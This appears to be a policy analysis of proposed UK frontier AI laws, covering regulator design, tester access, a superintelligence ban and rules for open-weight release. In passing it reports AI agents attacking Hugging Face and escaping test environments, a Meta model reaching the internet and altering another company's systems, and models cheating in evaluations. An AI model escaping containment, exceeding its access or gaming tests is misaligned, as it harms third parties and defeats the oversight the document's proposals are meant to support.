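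In 2025 the campaign group ControlAI proposed turning AISI into the regulator and said the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* objects that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The objection is reasonable, because a company that shows AISI an embarrassing weakness today risks only a request to fix it, but might risk a fine if AISI were the regulator. However, few people in Britain can test a frontier model, so a separate regulator would have to compete with AISI for staff or rely on it in every disputed case.

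The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a much broader regulator in September 2026. It was concerned about harms such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, or that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Its bill would place light requirements on low-risk AI and heavier ones on high-risk AI, some of which might need approval before release. The bill might also ban some uses, including subliminal techniques, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks, and that their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk.

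That would help job candidates rejected by biased recruitment tools, while a frontier law would do little for them. But one regulator responsible for all recruitment tools and frontier models would need two very different sets of skills. Parliament could adopt both committees' ideas, and would probably find the frontier duties easier to enforce because they apply to so few companies.

Any frontier law must also define which models it covers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that a bill in the US House of Representatives would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and that officials would adjust this threshold every year. A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger because small models now match the best models of a year or so earlier. Capability tests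 are a better guide, though a developer would have to run them before knowing whether the law applied. The government's 2024 suggestion to combine a computing threshold with capability tests still makes sense.

The table arranges the main options from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who decides | What the developer must show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developing a covered model | The developer, under headings set by law | Its safety policy and test results | It publishes vague promises |
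| Incident reports | A serious incident or near miss | The developer first, then the regulator | What happened and what it has changed | It misses the incident or calls it minor |
| Access for testers | A new or much-changed model | The regulator | The model itself, with time and help to test it | Access comes late or is too limited |
| Independent verification | A safety claim about a high-risk model | An outside evaluator | The evidence behind the claim | The evaluator needs the developer's business |
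| Safety evidence before release | A planned launch | The regulator, using ministers' limits | That the risk is within those limits | Nobody can define or measure the limit |
| Controls on training and internal use | A high-risk training run or test | The regulator | Containment and monitoring | The regulator does not know the work is happening |
| Power to pause or prohibit | A risk the developer cannot control | The regulator or a minister | That it has stopped, and later that it has fixed the fault | The order comes too late or stops safe work |
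| Outright ban | Work towards a prohibited system | Prosecutors and courts | That it has stayed out of the prohibited work | The definition covers too much or too little |

### Disclosure and incident reports

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to launch it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

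It is too early to know whether these laws make AI safer. California's was in force in July 2026 but did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face that month. It may not even have required a report of the attack, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though another part of the definition covers some models that deceive their developers. A British law with a similar definition could fail to cover the kind of incident that led MPs to ask for legislation.

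The business committee wants compulsory reports to include near misses. Who receives the reports also matters because, according to written evidence published by UK Parliament, AISI would get no incident data under the cyber security bill as first drafted, so the government's best technical experts might not see them.

But a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic at first missed its own models' breaches. A useful law would therefore also require developers to record what their agents do and review the records, so that careless companies don't have less to report than careful ones.

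Staff may also know about a danger that their employer prefers not to report. SCL reports that former employees of AI companies told the business committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties can discourage people from speaking up. The committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers. These would place very little burden on honest companies, but they would need to override confidentiality clauses. Many of the people with the most to report also work abroad.

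### Access and independent checks

A statutory right of access would let officials demand a model for testing. AISI has no such right, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it the model. In 2024 a Commons committee was concerned by reports that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. Ministers can reply that AISI has done well without a statutory right. In May 2026, less than four months before the Mythos 5.1 launch, a minister praised it as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment, according to a Westminster Brief transcript.

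A company could satisfy a badly written access law by giving testers the model just before launch, with its safeguards on and a limit on the number of questions. The law would have to say how long testers get and entitle them to a version without safeguards. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in the draft published before Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, has useful wording on access. It would let inspectors require technical help from a company. They could also test its model without the company watching and forbid it to keep a record of the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass.

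Independent verification goes further than access because it requires the developer to support its safety claims and an outsider to check them. The business committee would require this for "designated high-risk systems". Burnham has so far only offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation.

It is unclear who would do this checking. The committee hopes AI assurance will become a British export industry, which would mean many private evaluators. If developers chose and paid them, strict evaluators might lose work to lenient ones. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators and charging developers a fee.

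Even honest evaluators can be wrong. AISI, for example, misjudged how long Zero Energy would keep defeating the models. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran its tests properly and reported the results accurately, but the tests may still have missed some of what the model can do.

### Proving that a model is safe enough

The business committee would require developers of high-risk systems to produce a safety assessment before deployment, and independent experts would scrutinise it. If the assessment went badly, the regulator could delay or prohibit the launch. At present, others can only try to persuade a company not to launch.

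Suppose a developer wanted to offer the public a hosted model that could solve Zero Energy. The developer might have to show how often its filters blocked requests for help with an attack, how long expert testers took to get past them, and how quickly it could find and close a misused account. The regulator would compare the results with a limit that ministers had set, for example that a skilled tester should not be able to get a complete attack out of the model within a week.

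Ministers have set no limit of this kind, and the committee puts missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk at the top of its list of gaps. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and a minister who chose one would be publicly accepting that some attacks will succeed. But without a figure, the regulator would have to invent one or accept whatever the developer considered reasonable. Ministers could start with the dangers they understand best. They know enough to set a limit for hacking, but would struggle to set one for loss of control.

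The committee would require a new assessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. This suits closed models, because developers often alter them after launch. However, it would be hard to define which changes are material. AISI found that letting a model use more tokens considerably improved its hacking, so a system can become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

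Models can also make the evidence unreliable by cheating in tests. Mondaq notes AISI's finding that this cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models become more capable. A regulator should therefore want to see a record of how a model reached its answers as well as its score.

### Training and internal use

The attacks by AI agents in 2026 happened during tests, and the committee wants safeguards to apply while a developer is still building a system. A regulator could require live monitoring, a check that a supposedly isolated computer has no internet connection, and approval before anyone tests a model with its safeguards off. These measures are much cheaper than delaying a launch, and they deal directly with what went wrong.

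They should cover everyone who runs such tests, including outside evaluators and AISI, since both had a part in the 2026 incidents.

The regulator would also have to know that the work was taking place, because training runs, unlike launches, are not public. Developers could register large runs, and data centres could report large customers, but neither measure would reveal dangerous experiments that used little computing power. The regulator would have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to find those.

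### Orders to stop

Under the committee's proposals, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested similar emergency powers that would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

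A power to stop development or suspend a service would make the lighter duties more useful, because the government could act on what it learns from them. But a mistaken order could disrupt a hospital that depends on the suspended service, or a developer might lose months of work over a false alarm. Any such law would need to define clearly when the power can be used, limit how long an order lasts and allow a quick appeal.

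ControlAI's draft has some of these protections. A minister could give a company an emergency direction if one of its models had reached, or was approaching, a level of dangerous ability that posed a material risk to national security. The company need not have broken any rule. The minister would have to give reasons, consider milder measures and limit the direction to six months. The minister could renew it only after explaining why to Parliament. But the draft doesn't set out a quick way for the company to appeal.

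The US bill would impose a much blunter pause. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any advanced system until a new government department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. If the pause applied to a model already in use, the developer might be unable to retrain it to correct a dangerous fault.

### Making developers pay for harm

Parliament could also rely more on the courts, by making developers compensate the people their models harm. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent harm, and no official would have to decide in advance what was safe. Both committees want the law on responsibility to be clearer. The human rights committee says large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to their customers, who are often less able to spot a problem.

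Existing law provides some remedies. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusions on when businesses and individuals might be liable for harm done by AI. For instance, a professional who used AI carelessly could be liable for negligence, and some product rules could apply even if nobody was at fault.

Liability works best when the harm is moderate and its cause is clear. Someone rejected by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved, and no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic that its model had helped someone start. So liability can reinforce the duties on frontier developers but is a poor replacement for them.

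### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, telling MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

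The bill defines superintelligence by its effects. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities. In ControlAI's draft these are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The American equivalent, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that month, instead defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

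A definition by effect avoids arguments about what intelligence is and focuses on what the public has reason to fear. But nobody can safely test whether a system meets the definition, and it may cover more than its supporters intend. A prosecutor could argue that a model capable of breaking into a well-defended network could already make a police force ineffective. The defence would reply that disrupting one force does not seriously damage national security. Because the draft's maximum penalty is life in prison, anyone at risk of prosecution should be able to find out beforehand which argument is right.

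Because it would be too late to act once a superintelligent system existed, the draft also controls three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, meaning above all computing power. Large suppliers would record who uses it, how much they use and, if known, what for. Any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.
- **Skills**, meaning a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data.
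- **Accelerants**, meaning scientific aims that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, AI that carries out AI research with substantial autonomy, and makes working on it a crime.

The register of computing power is the most practical of these. Ministers could adopt it without the ban, and it would help a regulator find out about large training runs. It would work less well if developers split their work between many suppliers.

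The controls on skills are much harder to apply, because filtering out material about hacking could also make a model worse at programming. The draft also treats deliberately improving one of the listed skills as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A British company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks, to find weaknesses for them to repair, might risk prosecution. AISI might have to be careful too, because the ban would bind the government.

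The draft includes measures to limit these effects. Before imposing precautions, ministers would have to publish the threats they had in mind and explain how each precaution would help and why it was no more restrictive than necessary. They would review that assessment at least every six months. Companies that reported an accident could get some protection from prosecution if they had taken proper measures beforehand.

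The ban on automated AI research relates most clearly to the danger Burnham described in November: AI building its successors without human control. But the ban is very broad, covering research in which AI influences the methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. Developers may already work this way on routine tasks, such as letting an agent choose how to test a new version of a program. A narrower offence could cover only agents that train or redesign frontier models without human approval.

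ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would not apply to work done wholly abroad, so on its own the ban would mostly affect research in Britain, including at Google DeepMind. The draft calls domestic prohibition a first step towards an international agreement, which ministers would have a duty to seek. If other countries refused, Britain would have given up the research without removing the danger, though having its own law might make Britain more persuasive if some agreed.

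Narayan, answering for the government in December 2025, told Parliament that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament). But on the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach". It was instead exploring narrower action against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

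The Commons had listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it. They debate private members' bills in order on these Fridays, and if time runs out, a remaining bill can go forward without a debate only if no MP calls out "object". The American bill also has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### The case for holding back

Opponents of new duties begin with the government's general approach. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan repeated in April 2026 that "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Existing regulators know those uses well, and a new regulator might repeat or contradict their rules. Companies would then spend money on lawyers without making anybody safer.

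This is a good argument against putting every AI system under one new law, and it counts against the human rights committee's proposal more than the business committee's. It applies much less to frontier developers. The government itself made an exception for them in 2024, and no sector regulator supervises training runs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests keeping rules for uses of AI and adding a flexible regulator for the most advanced development.

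The objection about growth is harder to answer. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer described the British worry as a fear of impeding growth, with Europe cited as a place where regulation had damaged innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Most British companies use frontier AI rather than build it, so a law that didn't apply to them directly could still hurt them if foreign developers launched later in Britain or invested elsewhere. Small developers might also struggle with compliance costs that large ones could easily afford. According to SCL, the Lords communications committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the biggest firms shape the rules in their own favour.

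Supporters reply that businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. The business committee says AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It calculated this from estimates by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. But the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute with or without a safety law. It doesn't show how much of the gain depends on trust, or whether a new regulator would increase trust.

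The evidence on the other side is not much better. The Centre for the Governance of AI found only slightly more delayed or withheld releases in the EU than in the UK, and the EU has other digital laws that may explain part of the difference. A frontier law that applied to a handful of companies would probably cost the economy little, unless it made one of them withdraw an important model from Britain.

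Rules can also date quickly. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit the direction AI is taking. The witness preferred bodies such as the Regulatory Innovation Office, which can adjust the rules over time. AISI's measurements support this concern. Within three months, AISI had to revise its estimate of how fast AI's hacking ability was growing, so a legal threshold based on the earlier estimate would soon have been out of date.

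The usual solution is to put the duties in an Act and the technical details in regulations or codes, as the Tony Blair Institute recommends. That keeps the law up to date, but it gives ministers and officials a lot of power that Parliament will rarely examine closely. Peers have already made this complaint about the cyber security bill. Parliament could compromise by fixing the purpose and maximum penalties in the Act and making the rest expire unless MPs renewed it.

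Finally, compulsion might damage developers' existing co-operation with AISI. They have given it versions of their models without safeguards, which they might not do for a regulator that could use the results against them. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would only partly solve this problem, because the business committee also wants AISI's evidence to inform the legal limits.

In September 2026 AISI lost early access without any new law, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Voluntary co-operation is less secure than it looked, but a British statute would not have changed the White House's position. American policy could also conflict with the heavier duties. The Standard reports that a US executive order rules out compulsory licensing before a new model's release. Developers instead share models with the US government through a voluntary process (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders,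 Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

These objections apply much more to some duties than to others. The case is strong for incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and safe testing conditions, which would cost little, would not go out of date quickly and need not delay a launch. A duty to prove safety before release might prevent more harm, but it could also delay useful products, and it cannot work until ministers say what they will accept.

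### How soon could a law apply?

The business committee wants its bill in the next parliamentary session. The current session began in May 2026, and Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Passing the bill and setting up a regulator would then take more time. The cyber security bill had still not become law in December 2026, more than a year after it was introduced.

The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply should come by about 18 January 2027. In his evidence to MPs on 30 November, Burnham concentrated on the G20 and gave little sign that he would accept the proposal. The committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

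An open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy could appear by July 2027, so such models may be widely available by late that year. A regulator that started work in 2028 could still supervise the developers of newer models, but it would be too late to put conditions on the release of the earlier one.

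## What conditions could the law place on open release?

Parliament could let developers publish any model, ban them from publishing the most dangerous ones, or choose something in between, such as compulsory testing or a delay. Only conditions that apply before publication can keep a dangerous model's weights from spreading. Those conditions need a threshold to separate dangerous models from the rest, and nobody has found a good one. The European Union's main threshold, based on computing power, would have missed one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025.

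### What the committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as the eighth of its ten gaps. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. The committee also expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption, so systems built abroad could become embedded across the British economy. A dangerous fault in one of them would then affect ordinary businesses as well as giving criminals something to exploit.

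The committee's proposed regulator could delay or prohibit deployment. For an open-weight model, it would have to issue the order before the weights go online, so it would need to know about the release in advance. The bill would also have to define "deployment" to include publishing weights, since a developer that publishes them may never run the model for anyone.

The committee's plan to reassess a system after a material change also needs care with open-weight models, because third parties make most of the changes and do not report them to the developer. An assessor would therefore have to anticipate those changes before the model is released.

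The committee also wants ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 within three months, by about 18 February 2027. The objectives should include co-operation on high-risk releases, along with named ministers and milestones.

Burnham may be more sympathetic to such controls than his office's summary of the four guardrails suggests. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister said developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, this would rule out openly releasing any model that a criminal would want, but he offered it as a principle to start a conversation and did not mention weights.

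### Publish first, monitor afterwards

Currently, a developer can publish a model whenever it likes, and AISI can then download and test the weights. Nobody decides whether the release is acceptable, so neither the developer nor AISI has to prove that it is or is not.

The government could monitor published models much more closely without restricting them. AISI could retest older models each year with newer tools and track the altered versions that people share. Police and the NCSC could try to record which model an attacker had used. This would cost little and would supply some of the missing evidence on marginal risk. The main weakness is that if the tests show a model is dangerous, it is too late to stop its release.

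Regulating closed models but not open release might also encourage developers to publish their models' weights, which they cannot undo. Baroness Stowell, then chair of the Lords communications committee, said in 2024 that the government must not take sides between open and closed technology, according to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*. But the law would favour open release if a developer had to prove that its hosted model was safe and could avoid that duty by publishing the weights.

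### Notice and testing

Parliament could require developers to notify AISI, perhaps 60 days before publishing a highly capable model, and to hand over the weights. AISI would test the model as an attacker might use it, with its refusals removed, good tools and plenty of computing time. OpenAI ran similar tests on gpt-oss, but it was judging its own product.

The developer would still decide whether to publish, and would have to prove only that it had given the testers what they needed. That would make the duty fairly easy to enforce and avoid an argument about how much risk is acceptable. Even if the developer went ahead, the NCSC would have up to two months to warn hospitals and software suppliers. A developer might also hesitate to publish a model that AISI had just called dangerous, because victims' lawyers could cite the finding in court.

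The rule would fail if the developer ignored a bad result. It could also fail by becoming a ban that nobody had approved. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes this happening in the United States. Its author is a former White House official, and the post carries a disclaimer that the views are not OpenAI's. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. The author argues that the programme worked as compulsory approval in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He expected that officials without a standard would refuse every request for a general release.

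He turned out to be too pessimistic about the refusals, because American developers have since released several frontier models. But the danger he describes is real for a small agency with too many models to test. A British law could reduce it by setting a deadline, after which the developer could publish whether or not AISI had finished testing. The law would extend the deadline for a developer that withheld information.

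### Staged release

A staged-release rule would apply once tests showed that a model had crossed a set level of dangerous ability. The developer could offer the model to vetted users and then to the public as a hosted service, but a regulator would decide when the developer could publish the weights. Before moving to each new stage, the developer would have to show that the previous one had gone well enough.

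The delay is worth imposing if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that publication would cause a serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *q* the share of it that waiting would prevent, and *c* the cost of waiting. The delay is worthwhile if:

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

Suppose publishing a model immediately had a 5% chance of causing one more attack as costly as the £300 million one on Marks & Spencer, and spending six months fixing the model first would halve the expected harm. The delay would then be worth up to £7.5 million, which may be less than the delay would cost a developer whose business depends on publishing early. If the model could help hundreds of gangs, the delay would be worth far more than it cost. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, but writing them down shows where the regulator and the developer disagree.

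The formula also shows why staged release suits hacking better than biology: for a pathogen, *H* could be enormous but *q* close to zero.

A staged release can produce the wrong kind of evidence. A year of hosted use shows how people behave when the developer can watch them and block their requests. It provides much less evidence of what they would do with a copy whose safeguards they have removed. Hosted use still helps show what the model can do and gives defenders time, but the regulator would need separate tests on altered weights before it allowed publication. A regulator that feared blame might also extend the delay repeatedly, so each extension should require new reasons.

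Staging can encourage openness as well as restrict it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models. It proposes giving laboratories legal protection to co-operate on security without breaking competition law if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The think tank admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Britain has too few frontier developers to do this on the same scale, but it could require a similar promise in return for public funding or computing time.

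### Duties on hosts and users

The law could instead regulate the businesses between the developer and the public. If a regulator listed a model as dangerous, repositories would have to remove it and cloud companies would have to refuse to run it. The regulator would need evidence for the listing, while these businesses would only have to show that they had acted on it.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this could work better than sceptics expect. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and a law can reach the companies that provide these services. He accepts that some people would still find copies, but argues that driving a model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary users. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals ignore the bans.

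The comparison with gun bans is only partly convincing. Gun bans work partly by making guns scarce, but one copy of a model can supply any number of gangs, so takedowns would mainly stop inexperienced criminals and careless businesses.

Repositories could keep the most capable models available but ask people who download them to register an email address, then warn them if researchers find a fault. A water company, for example, would learn that its agent was unsafe, although copies already downloaded would not be recalled. Registration would reduce privacy, and people who obtained the file elsewhere would get no warning.

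The law could also place duties on British firms that use a model, such as monitoring their agents and keeping a way to stop them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to making deployers responsible for harms that the developer is better placed to prevent. This objection is good when the firm rents a closed model but weaker when it has downloaded the weights, because then only the firm can monitor the agent, replace it or switch it off. But a small firm cannot test a frontier model for hidden faults, so the duties should cover how the firm runs the model and not every defect the model already had.

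### Liability and offences

The law could instead let anyone publish and punish or compensate for harm afterwards. A victim would have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the developer had been careless and that this caused the loss. A prosecutor would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

Both would struggle with open weights. A hospital might recover the attacker's files without learning which model had written them. The developer would argue that the attacker could have used another model, so a judge would have to decide the question of marginal risk for a single attack. The developer would also argue that the attacker's choice caused the damage, not publishing the weights.

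Liability would be more useful if Parliament tied it to what developers do before release. A developer that ran the required tests and acted on the results could have a defence, while one that skipped them would have to prove that its model did not contribute to the harm. Insurers might then refuse to cover companies that had not done the tests, so the rule could influence companies before anyone was hurt.

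The committee wants ministers to ensure that harmful misuse and "activities that enable it" are both criminal offences. Existing offences mostly cover people who intend a crime. A new one could cover anyone who removes the safeguards from a listed model and distributes the result, knowing that it gives people serious help with an attack. It would need an exception for security researchers, who remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. It would not deter many of those who share models anonymously, because they don't expect to be caught.

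### Prohibition

The strictest option is to ban anyone from publishing a model above a threshold. Ministers would set the threshold, the regulator would decide whether a model had crossed it, and the developer could appeal to a tribunal. The developer could still offer the model as a hosted service.

Under a prohibition, the burden of proof is especially important. If the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, most models will go online, because there is very little good evidence on biological risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, would make developers prove that a system is suitable for release. Özcan and colleagues similarly want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

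Placing the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because nobody can reverse an open release. But a developer cannot prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for its model, so a strict rule would block the release of every model above the threshold. A fairer standard would list the tests in advance and let the developer release the model if altered versions of it stayed below the limits. To refuse a model that passed, the regulator would have to show specific evidence of a danger the tests had missed.

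A prohibition would fail worst if it stopped a useful British model while similar ones remained available abroad. Even without that problem, a threshold set too low would keep hospitals and researchers from using models that do little harm, and one set too high would prohibit nothing, even though the law would look strict.

### A tiered approach

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which evidence of safety determines how open a release can be, rather than a choice between openness and secrecy. They object that one company is free to publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta, for instance, published its most advanced Llama models of 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

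They divide the work among three groups. Developers and their funders build and distribute the models, evaluators and standards bodies define the thresholds, and governments enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse. This resembles the business committee's separation of AISI from the regulator.

A British law might turn the principle into four levels, for example:

- A model whose altered versions show no worrying ability could go straight online.
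- A model that matches the open-weight models available on a fixed date could also go online, but only after notice and with its test results.
- A model with a new hacking ability would start as a hosted service, and its developer could publish the weights once defenders had had time to respond.
- A model that gave serious help with making a pathogen would stay closed, although approved researchers could study its weights.

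Under the second level, a developer keeps the right to publish something that people can already get. Ministers would have to move the date occasionally and should do so openly, because each move would mean accepting more risk.

Restrictions of this kind might even protect openness. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues warn that one major misuse could turn the public against open models. A government responding to a disaster would probably write a broader and worse law than one that had set clear thresholds beforehand. But the same argument could justify almost any restriction milder than a law passed in a panic, so a government still has to show that each level does some good.

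### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act treats most open models more leniently than closed ones, but not the most capable. To qualify for the lenient treatment, a developer must publish a model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Under European Commission guidance, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not count.

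A developer that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on its model. If it is non-European, it also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. All qualifying developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These exemptions are sensible, since much of the information is already public.

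The EU AI Act's exemptions for open models do not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model has the full set of safety duties, including protecting the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of its test results, its size and how many people use it.

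A developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training data

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to use the weight and four to adjust it. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the training data would put it above.

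DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. It then built its R1 reasoning model from V3 with comparatively little extra training. Özcan and colleagues describe the models that DeepSeek and OpenAI announced in early 2025 as comparable. The Commission could have designated R1 individually, but the automatic test would not have covered it.

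The rules have a second gap, which concerns people who modify published models. The Commission's guidance generally treats them as developers of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a published model dangerous will usually have no duties under this part of the Act.

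The EU also publishes a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand. The Commission can tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model after release, but that would achieve little once people had copied the model.

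### The American argument over testing

The United States spent the summer of 2026 debating whether its federal testing programme should cover open-weight models. By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for voluntary review. Meta was the last holdout, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #4*. Meta said it hoped to sign soon.

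Some officials also wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for their developers' alleged distillation of American models. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign against this. MacCarthy thinks the campaign succeeded too well, because the review programme apparently excluded all open-weight models, American as well as Chinese.

He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models in general would be "a terrible idea", but he argues that a developer's decision to publish the weights has no bearing on whether the model needs testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after launching the model, and planned to publish the weights of the next version. On MacCarthy's account of the programme, that version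 could avoid review because its weights would be public, even though publication would make it harder to correct.

Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so officials should test the model without them. This answers opponents who say that testing the safeguards is pointless for that reason. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That understates the difference, since a closed developer decides who may fine-tune its model and can watch them do it.

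MacCarthy also argues that governments must be able to prohibit a model that fails review, because the review would otherwise be ineffective. He wants to make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the American market, which he thinks would give the US government something to offer China in negotiations. That condition is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because its developer may not be selling anything.

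US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency shutdown power. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Critics still worried about open source, because a regulator could later change the thresholds. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the full bill, replied that no law can both address catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any model under any circumstances.

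He is right if a published model could ever cause a catastrophe that other defences would not prevent. A supporter of open release can reject that assumption or accept the risk for the sake of openness, but cannot promise both absolute freedom and protection. The critics also have a point about power, because a threshold that officials can lower at will gives a small developer little security, even if the current one does not affect it. Parliament could meet both concerns by leaving most open release unrestricted, writing the threshold into law, and letting ministers lower it only with a vote of both Houses.

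### Where to put the threshold

Computing power has advantages as a threshold. Inspectors can check it against electricity and hardware records, and developers cannot lower it by making a model perform badly in a test. It also means that small developers do not have to prove that they are harmless.

A training-compute threshold doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek V3 shows that a more efficient design can deliver more ability for the same computing. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the small model's own total may leave out most of the computing behind its ability. A huge model for writing novels could cross the threshold without posing much danger. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a Californian bill partly because it singled out large models regardless of their risk. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from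 ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that the experts who later advised California agreed that size was not enough and wanted to consider evaluations of risk and a model's "downstream footprint". A regulator can measure the footprint of a hosted model by counting its users. For an open-weight model it has only download figures, which omit private copies and come too late to help decide whether to allow the release.

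Capability tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to control, but their results vary by chance. Suppose the law restricted any model that completed The Last Ones in at least three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still be restricted about 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would avoid restriction about 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors but make the test more expensive.

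The success rate per attempt can also mislead when models have very different prices. If an attacker could buy 45 attempts with a cheaper model for the price of one attempt with a better model, and the cheaper model had a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. A real victim might notice the failures and respond, so the attempts would not be fully independent. Even so, a threshold based on what an attacker can achieve for a fixed budget would be better than one based on a single attempt.

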